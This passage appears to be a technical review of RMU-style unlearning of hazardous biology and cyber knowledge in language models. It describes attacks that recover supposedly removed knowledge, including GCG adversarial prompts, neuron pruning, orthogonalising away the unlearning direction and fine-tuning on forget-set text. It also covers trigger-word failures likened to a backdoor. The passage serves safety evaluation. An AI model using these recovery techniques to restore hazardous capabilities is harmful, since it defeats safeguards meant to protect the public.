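Several seeds are necessary because RMU's results can vary widely, and a single run may be far from the average. *REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) tuned RMU and six other methods on one seed and tested them on six new random splits of the data. The task was to make Llama-3-8B forget memorised social security numbers, email addresses and web links. For the social security numbers, RMU's overall score averaged 16.4, with a standard deviation of 9.1. The model could still reproduce 38.7% of the numbers it was meant to keep, with a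 standard deviation of 14.9. Part of this spread comes from the data, since each split had different numbers to forget.

With five seeds per method and a standard deviation of 2 points, a difference between the methods would have to be nearly 3 points to be distinguishable from chance. Using the same random direction u and text order for both methods at each seed should lower that threshold, because some of the variation would then affect both equally.

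Such a test would be feasible, at 102 runs. Dang and colleagues already report 116 runs of Adaptive RMU with Wikitext, one for each of 29 layers in four models. Four target lengths and three retain weights make 12 settings for each of the two methods. Trying them at three layers of one model takes 72 runs, and repeating the chosen settings with five seeds takes another 30. Running the test again with related retain texts, and with α tuned for them, would double the number of runs but would show whether the result depends on an easy retain set.

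## Whether the variants resist recovery and spare ordinary questions

WMDP and MMLU measure how a model answers plain questions when nobody is trying to get around the unlearning. A company that relies on an unlearned model also needs to know the model's forget-robustness and retain-robustness. Forget-robustness is the ability to withstand attempts to recover the unlearned knowledge. Retain-robustness is the ability to keep answering harmless questions that contain a word from the forget set, such as the name of a virus or a hacking tool.

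Resisting recovery can conflict with sparing ordinary questions, because RMU trains the model to produce a long random vector when forget-set text triggers it. Triggering this response on more text can block more attacks, but it can also spoil answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model that wrote nonsense whenever a prompt contained the word "virus" would be hard to exploit, but a doctor could not use it to answer questions about viruses.

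### The argument from the attacker's gradient

The paper that introduced Adaptive RMU argues that models unlearned by misdirection resist adversarial prompts. It considers GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an attack that adds a string of tokens to a harmful question so that the model answers it. GCG needs access to the model's weights because it uses gradients to estimate which token changes would make the wanted answer more likely. It then tries the most promising changes.

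Dang and colleagues reason as follows:

1. In a well-unlearned model, every token of a hazardous prompt has the activation c·u + ε at the target layer, where ε is a small error.
2. The attacker's loss depends on the prompt only through these activations, because the later layers receive nothing else.
3. The vector c·u is the same for every prompt, so changing a token can't change it.
4. The gradient with respect to the tokens therefore comes only from ε, and it approaches zero as ε does.
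5. Without a usable gradient, the attacker can't tell which token changes would help.

A small error doesn't guarantee a small gradient. The function 0.01·sin(1000t) stays within 0.01 of zero, but its slope reaches 10. A small gradient also doesn't necessarily stop GCG, which uses gradients to rank candidate tokens, because dividing every gradient by 1,000 doesn't change the ranking.

The assumption that hazardous prompts produce almost exactly c·u is a bigger problem. Training pushes the activations for biology papers and hacking code towards that vector, but the training data doesn't include questions with strings of odd tokens attached. The attacker is searching for prompts on which the training fails to generalise. Even on ordinary hazardous prompts, the published RMU model seems to keep much of the original activation h and add c·u to it. If the activation is h + c·u, it still varies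 with the prompt exactly as h does, and normalisation weakens that variation without removing it.

The argument is about RMU, and one step fails for Adaptive RMU because its target length depends on the text. Even perfect training would therefore leave the attacker a gradient. But that gradient would affect only the length of a vector whose direction never changes, and normalisation removes most of the effect of length. So if the argument worked for RMU, it would probably work for Adaptive RMU too.

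Dang and colleagues ran no attack to test their analysis. They cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which GCG failed to extract hazardous answers from RMU models, which they say implicitly verifies the analysis. That experiment was qualitative, and it can't distinguish between the two most important explanations for the failure, that the knowledge was gone or that it was intact but the gradient leading to it was hidden.

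Hiding the gradient does not remove the knowledge. Someone who can't follow the unlearned model's gradient may still be able to recover the knowledge by using another model's gradient, editing the weights or retraining them. The argument therefore shows at most that one method of searching for prompts becomes harder. The same group has since moved towards this view. The original paper describes RMU as erasing knowledge, while their later paper on random perturbations describes unlearning methods as ones that "hide rather than erase target knowledge".

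### Attacks on RMU and Adaptive RMU

That later paper contains the most direct comparison of how well the two methods resist attack. Dang and colleagues attacked Zephyr-7B models with the target at layer 7, using c = 6.5 for RMU and β = 3 for Adaptive RMU. They assumed the attacker had full access to the weights of both the unlearned and original models. They built each attack from one of the two forget sets and tested it on both subjects. The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology, which was 64.5 before unlearning.

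| Attack | RMU, biology texts | Adaptive RMU, biology texts | RMU, cyber texts | Adaptive RMU, cyber texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.0 | 29.4 | 28.0 | 29.4 |
| Stronger adversarial prompts | 30.9 | 43.9 | 27.4 | 41.3 |
| Pruning | 57.7 | 57.0 | 53.9 | 53.1 |
| Removing the unlearning direction | 64.0 | 64.8 | 61.2 | 61.4 |

Removing the unlearning direction by orthogonalisation, the same edit that undid the additive variant, restores essentially all of the lost biology knowledge under both methods. It works almost as well when the direction comes from cybersecurity texts, which suggests that training added much the same vector for both subjects. The knowledge was therefore still in the weights under both methods, and scaling the target by the activation norm had not removed it.

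Pruning switches off neurons that seem to matter for the unlearning but not for general text. It recovers about 80% of the lost accuracy with either method. The scores are the best of 25 pruning settings, so they slightly overstate how well the attack works, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

The methods differ only under adversarial prompts. An improved version of GCG raised RMU's biology accuracy by about 3 points and Adaptive RMU's by 14.5, which gave Adaptive RMU almost half of the original model's lead over guessing. Prompts built from cybersecurity texts produced a similar gap on the biology questions. Adaptive RMU also resisted less well than RMU on the cybersecurity questions, but by less than three points. The gradient argument predicts that both methods should resist, and it fits RMU far better than Adaptive RMU, which the same paper proposed.

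The evidence is too limited to conclude that scaling the target causes the weakness, since there is only one trained model per method and each attack depends on a search that can go well or badly. The two models had nearly the same accuracy before the attack, so the gap isn't simply because one had forgotten more. The additive variant with a random steering vector fell within that gap, at 37.0.

Dang and colleagues also tried to read answers directly from the activations with the logit lens, and recovered nothing from either model. This is a weak test because they applied it at the last layer, where it reads almost the same information as the model's normal output. If the random vector has disrupted the computation from layer 7 onwards, there may be no answer left to read at the last layer.

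How much these results matter depends on who has access to the weights. A customer who can only send prompts to a company's server cannot use pruning or orthogonalisation. For the company that Li and colleagues had in mind, prompts are the main threat, and Adaptive RMU has so far looked worse against them than the original RMU.

### One word in an ordinary question

Retain-robustness requires a different test, one without an attacker. Dang and colleagues took MMLU questions and replaced one randomly chosen wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the biology forget set. A question about facial nerves might then have the name of a virus as one of its four options. The right answer stays where it was, and the new option is so out of place that the question should become easier, as it does for the original model.

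| Zephyr-7B | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with the added term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| Random steering vector | 28.4 | 56.6 | 48.8 |

The three methods score almost the same on the usual two benchmarks, but a single irrelevant term lowers the MMLU accuracy of each by 8 to 13 points. Dang and colleagues report drops of 19.0% for RMU, 30.2% for Adaptive RMU and 20.8% for the random steering vector, relative to the original model's accuracy. The scores in the table give slightly different drops of 21%, 28% and 18%. Adaptive RMU has the largest drop in both sets of figures, but the order of the other two is uncertain.

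Longer phrases from the forget set reduce scores more. With two-token phrases that closely matched the subject of their source documents, RMU scored 52.7 and Adaptive RMU 49.3. With sixteen-token phrases of the same kind, they scored 41.8 and 39.8. Less typical phrases had a smaller effect. Adaptive RMU scored two to four points lower than RMU at every length tested, but every test used the same pair of trained models, so the results don't independently confirm each other.

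Zephyr-7B may be a mild case. With ordinary RMU, the added term cut MMLU accuracy from 58.2 to 27.2 on Mistral-7B, barely above guessing, and from 60.3 to 34.4 on Llama-3-8B. Dang and colleagues didn't run this test on Adaptive RMU for either model.

They compare the effect to a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. During unlearning, the model learns to associate forget-set words with the random vector. When such a word turns up in a harmless question, the random vector appears at that position, and later layers carry it to the rest of the question through attention. The training does little to teach the model to distinguish a hazardous topic from a passing mention of a word like "virus", because Wikitext contains few examples of the difference.

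The problem also affects methods based on preference optimisation, the family that includes NPO. Six of these methods lost about 43% of the original accuracy on average, compared with 23% for the three misdirection methods.

The ranking was different when Dang and colleagues used GCG to make the models fail on ordinary MMLU questions. RMU scored 33.6 and Adaptive RMU 38.5, against 40.3 for the original model. Misspellings and synonyms lowered both methods' scores by about three points at most. So Adaptive RMU isn't more fragile in every respect, and its weakness seems specific to the words it was trained to react to.

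### Target length and the advice to prefer early layers

The length of the target vector affects retain-robustness as well as forgetting, because a longer random vector at one position disturbs the rest of the question more. With the target at layer 7, Dang and colleagues tried a range of values for c and β, and accuracy on MMLU questions with the added term tended to fall as either grew.

Their theoretical explanation treats the word's effect as small random noise, with variance η, added to the question's activations. To a first approximation, the change in the model's output is then also random, with variance proportional to η, and a longer target vector raises η. The conclusion is plausible, but noise is an odd description of a vector whose direction is fixed before training. Changes measured at layer 7 looked roughly bell-shaped and centred on zero along the two directions of greatest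 variation, but that doesn't rule out a consistent push along u in the few tokens that matter.

Based on this sweep, they recommend early target layers as the safer choice, because deeper layers need larger values of c or β, and larger values harm retain-robustness. This advice is in tension with the original case for Adaptive RMU, which was that it makes the deeper layers usable.

The experiment never varied the layer, so it doesn't support the advice, though the advice may be right. Activations are usually longer at deeper layers, so a longer target there doesn't necessarily disturb them more. The argument is stronger for β, which already accounts for the norm, but only if deeper layers need a larger β.

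Unlearning at an early layer could also have the opposite effect, because the first few layers have had little chance to combine a word with its context. A model that must detect hazardous text that early may have to rely more on individual words, and would then react to "SARS-CoV-2" wherever it appears. Running the added-term test on models unlearned at several depths, with equal WMDP scores, would settle the question with little effort.

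### Random Noise Augmentation

To repair retain-robustness, Dang and colleagues propose Random Noise Augmentation (RNA). It leaves the forget loss alone and changes the retain loss. At each step, the program adds a random vector δ to the frozen model's activations on retain-set text, and the model in training has to match the result:

α·E‖h(x_R) − (h_frozen(x_R) + δ)‖²

Each entry of δ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance ν. This noise is meant to blur the boundary between text that triggers the random vector and text that doesn't, so that a single word no longer triggers it. RNA needs no extra pass through the network and also works with losses computed from the model's output.

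On Zephyr-7B, RNA raised RMU's accuracy on MMLU questions with the added term from 47.3 to 52.3, and Adaptive RMU's from 43.3 to 56.6. Dang and colleagues report recovery rates (the share of lost accuracy regained) of 34.2% for RMU and 81.7% for Adaptive RMU, but the tabulated scores give about 40% and 81%. Ordinary MMLU accuracy barely changed, and WMDP accuracy rose by about 1.5 points. These results are from the best of ten noise levels for each method, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

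RNA helped less with longer phrases. It made RMU slightly worse at every length from two to sixteen tokens. It added about five points to Adaptive RMU's score at two and four tokens, but the scores printed for eight and sixteen tokens repeat those for two and four, which looks like a copying error.

The mathematical support for RNA is thin. Dang and colleagues derive the probability that the noise cancels or reverses the effect of a forget-set word:

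1/2 − (1/π)·arctan[ √(η/ν) / (1 + r) ]

Here η is the variance of the disturbance from the word, ν is the variance of the added noise, and r measures how much more sensitive the model's loss becomes when the word is present. If η = ν and r = 1, the probability is 35%. (The derivation mistakenly uses 1 + r instead of √(1 + r²). Correcting this lowers the figure to 30%.) The probability can never exceed 50%, and it reaches 50% only when the noise swamps everything else, making the effect equally likely to be positive or negative. This is a poor basis for the paper's claim that the protection holds with high probability. The proof also assumes that the finished model's activations are noisy, but RNA adds noise only during training.

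RNA poses a more basic puzzle for RMU and its variants. Its noise δ averages to zero, like a steering vector redrawn at every step, so on average the new retain loss equals the old one plus a constant. The average gradient is therefore unchanged, and RNA only adds randomness to the individual updates.

If ν is a variance, as the notation implies, then ν = 0.03 gives a noise vector of length 11 in 4,096 dimensions, longer than RMU's target of 6.5. The retain weight of 1,200 then multiplies the noise's effect on the gradient. The optimiser divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so less of each step goes to learning when the noise is heavy. RNA may therefore help partly by weakening the unlearning.

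An experiment on news articles supports this reading. Dang and colleagues applied RMU with c = 150 to a model that had memorised BBC articles, which badly damaged the model. Its score on questions about the articles fell from 64.2 to 13.7 for those it should forget, and to 18.0 for those it should keep. Adding RNA at the lowest noise level raised these scores to 48.6 and 43.5, reversing most of the forgetting along with most of the damage. On WMDP, RNA reverses much less of the forgetting, so weaker training may not fully explain the results there. Comparing RNA with plain RMU at a slightly smaller c, chosen to give the same WMDP score, would show how much weaker training leaves unexplained.

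RNA has a mixed effect on forget-robustness. Under the stronger adversarial prompts built from biology texts, it weakened RMU, raising biology accuracy from 30.9 to 42.8, but strengthened Adaptive RMU, lowering accuracy from 43.9 to 34.6. This reverses the ranking, so that with RNA, Adaptive RMU resists the attack better than RMU. Nothing about RNA should help one method and hurt the other, so swings of about ten points may be normal variation between trained models under this attack. That weakens the case that Adaptive RMU is inherently more vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

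Removing the unlearning direction restored five or six points less accuracy in models trained with RNA than in those trained without it, though biology accuracy still reached about 59%. But models trained with RNA relearned hazardous knowledge faster when fine-tuned on forget-set texts, and they also recovered more of it after fine-tuning on Wikitext, which contains no hazardous material. Dang and colleagues suggest that RNA smooths the loss and so makes any later training more efficient, but weaker unlearning would also explain the fine-tuning results.

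### Two broader benchmarks

The two benchmarks below, both from other groups, compare misdirection with a wider range of methods, but neither includes Adaptive RMU. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027; first released in October 2025) compared twelve methods on hazardous biology. Four belong to the misdirection family: plain RMU, RMU with latent adversarial training, TAR, and representation rerouting. TAR trains the model to resist later fine-tuning as part of unlearning, and representation rerouting turns activations away from their original direction instead of towards a random vector.

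Multiple-choice scores can overstate forgetting. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to write its own answers, another model judged that 70% of them contained the correct answer before unlearning. After RMU, 16% still did, even though multiple-choice accuracy was close to chance. After NPO, only 2% did, but much of that drop occurred because the model had lost the ability to write coherent text.

A smaller comparison on Qwen2.5-14B separates the kinds of fine-tuning. The table gives WMDP accuracy in per cent, except in the last row.

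| Qwen2.5-14B | RMU | NPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After unlearning | 32 | 36 |
| After fine-tuning on forget-set text | 79 | 69 |
| After fine-tuning on school maths | 32 | 60 |
| After fine-tuning on a language-inference task | 35 | 70 |
| After fine-tuning on film-review sentiment | 36 | 53 |
| School maths problems solved after unlearning | 90 | 0 |

A model unlearned with RMU relearns the removed knowledge when fine-tuned on data from the forget set, but not when fine-tuned on unrelated data. NPO resists relearning slightly better, but this matters little because the resulting model can't solve any school maths problems. RMU's resistance to unrelated data is an advantage for a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on ordinary tasks, though it would not stop a customer from restoring the knowledge by training on virology papers.

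RMU's unlearning also persisted after quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct's weights were cut to four bits, WMDP accuracy barely changed, from 27% to 26%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 60% to 56%.

Adding latent adversarial training to RMU did not consistently make it more robust. TAR was more robust, but it considerably reduced the model's ability to write answers and solve problems. Fan and colleagues found that misdirection methods were generally more vulnerable to adversarial prompts than methods that lower the probability of unwanted text.

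Diamant and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about prompts in August 2026. Their benchmark, WMDP++, adds adversarial prompts and harmless questions close to the forgotten subject. It doesn't include attacks on the weights, and plain RMU is the only misdirection method among the five methods they tested. The table gives their biology results on Zephyr-7B, with the highest accuracy that any of three prompt attacks achieved in the second column.

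| Method | WMDP biology | Under prompt attack | MMLU | Safe questions on nearby topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 65.9 | – | 58.7 | 98 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 47 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 54.1 | 52.8 | 28 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 47.4 | 67 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 52.7 | 36 |

ELM trains the model to answer as a novice would, and OrthoGrad removes the part of each forgetting update that conflicts with the retain set. Of the five methods, RMU best resists recovery through prompts and keeps the most general knowledge. The two attacks that don't need access to the weights recovered no biology knowledge from RMU.

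The more damaged model may look more robust because a model that can't answer any questions can't reveal unlearned knowledge either. This could explain part of the disagreement. In the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, NPO had the lower MMLU score and resisted prompts better. In Diamant and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, RMU was the heavily damaged model, and its MMLU score in the cybersecurity run was at the level of guessing, so its perfect resistance there is meaningless.

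Damage can't explain the Zephyr-7B results, however, where RMU kept the most knowledge and still gave up the least under attack. It also can't explain SimNPO on Llama-3-8B, which lost more general knowledge than RMU in the biology run but recovered to 60% under attack. In the comparison by Dang and colleagues, RMU on Zephyr-7B gained only about three points, which is closer to what Diamant and colleagues found. Plain RMU seems to withstand prompt attacks fairly well on Zephyr-7B, but whether it does on other models probably depends on the settings.

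The last column of the table is less favourable. RMU lost 51 points on safe biology questions near the forgotten subject, compared with only one point on MMLU. Its score on the equivalent cybersecurity questions fell from 96 to 46. Diamant and colleagues generated 100 questions for each subject with GPT-5.2, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity set. Each score has a margin of error of up to ten points, which is much smaller than either drop.

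When Diamant and colleagues put a few safe biology questions and their answers before each new one, the RMU model's score fell from 47% to 25%, no better than guessing. The original Zephyr-7B scored 99% with the same context. A student who asks several innocent virology questions in a row would be using the model in the same way.
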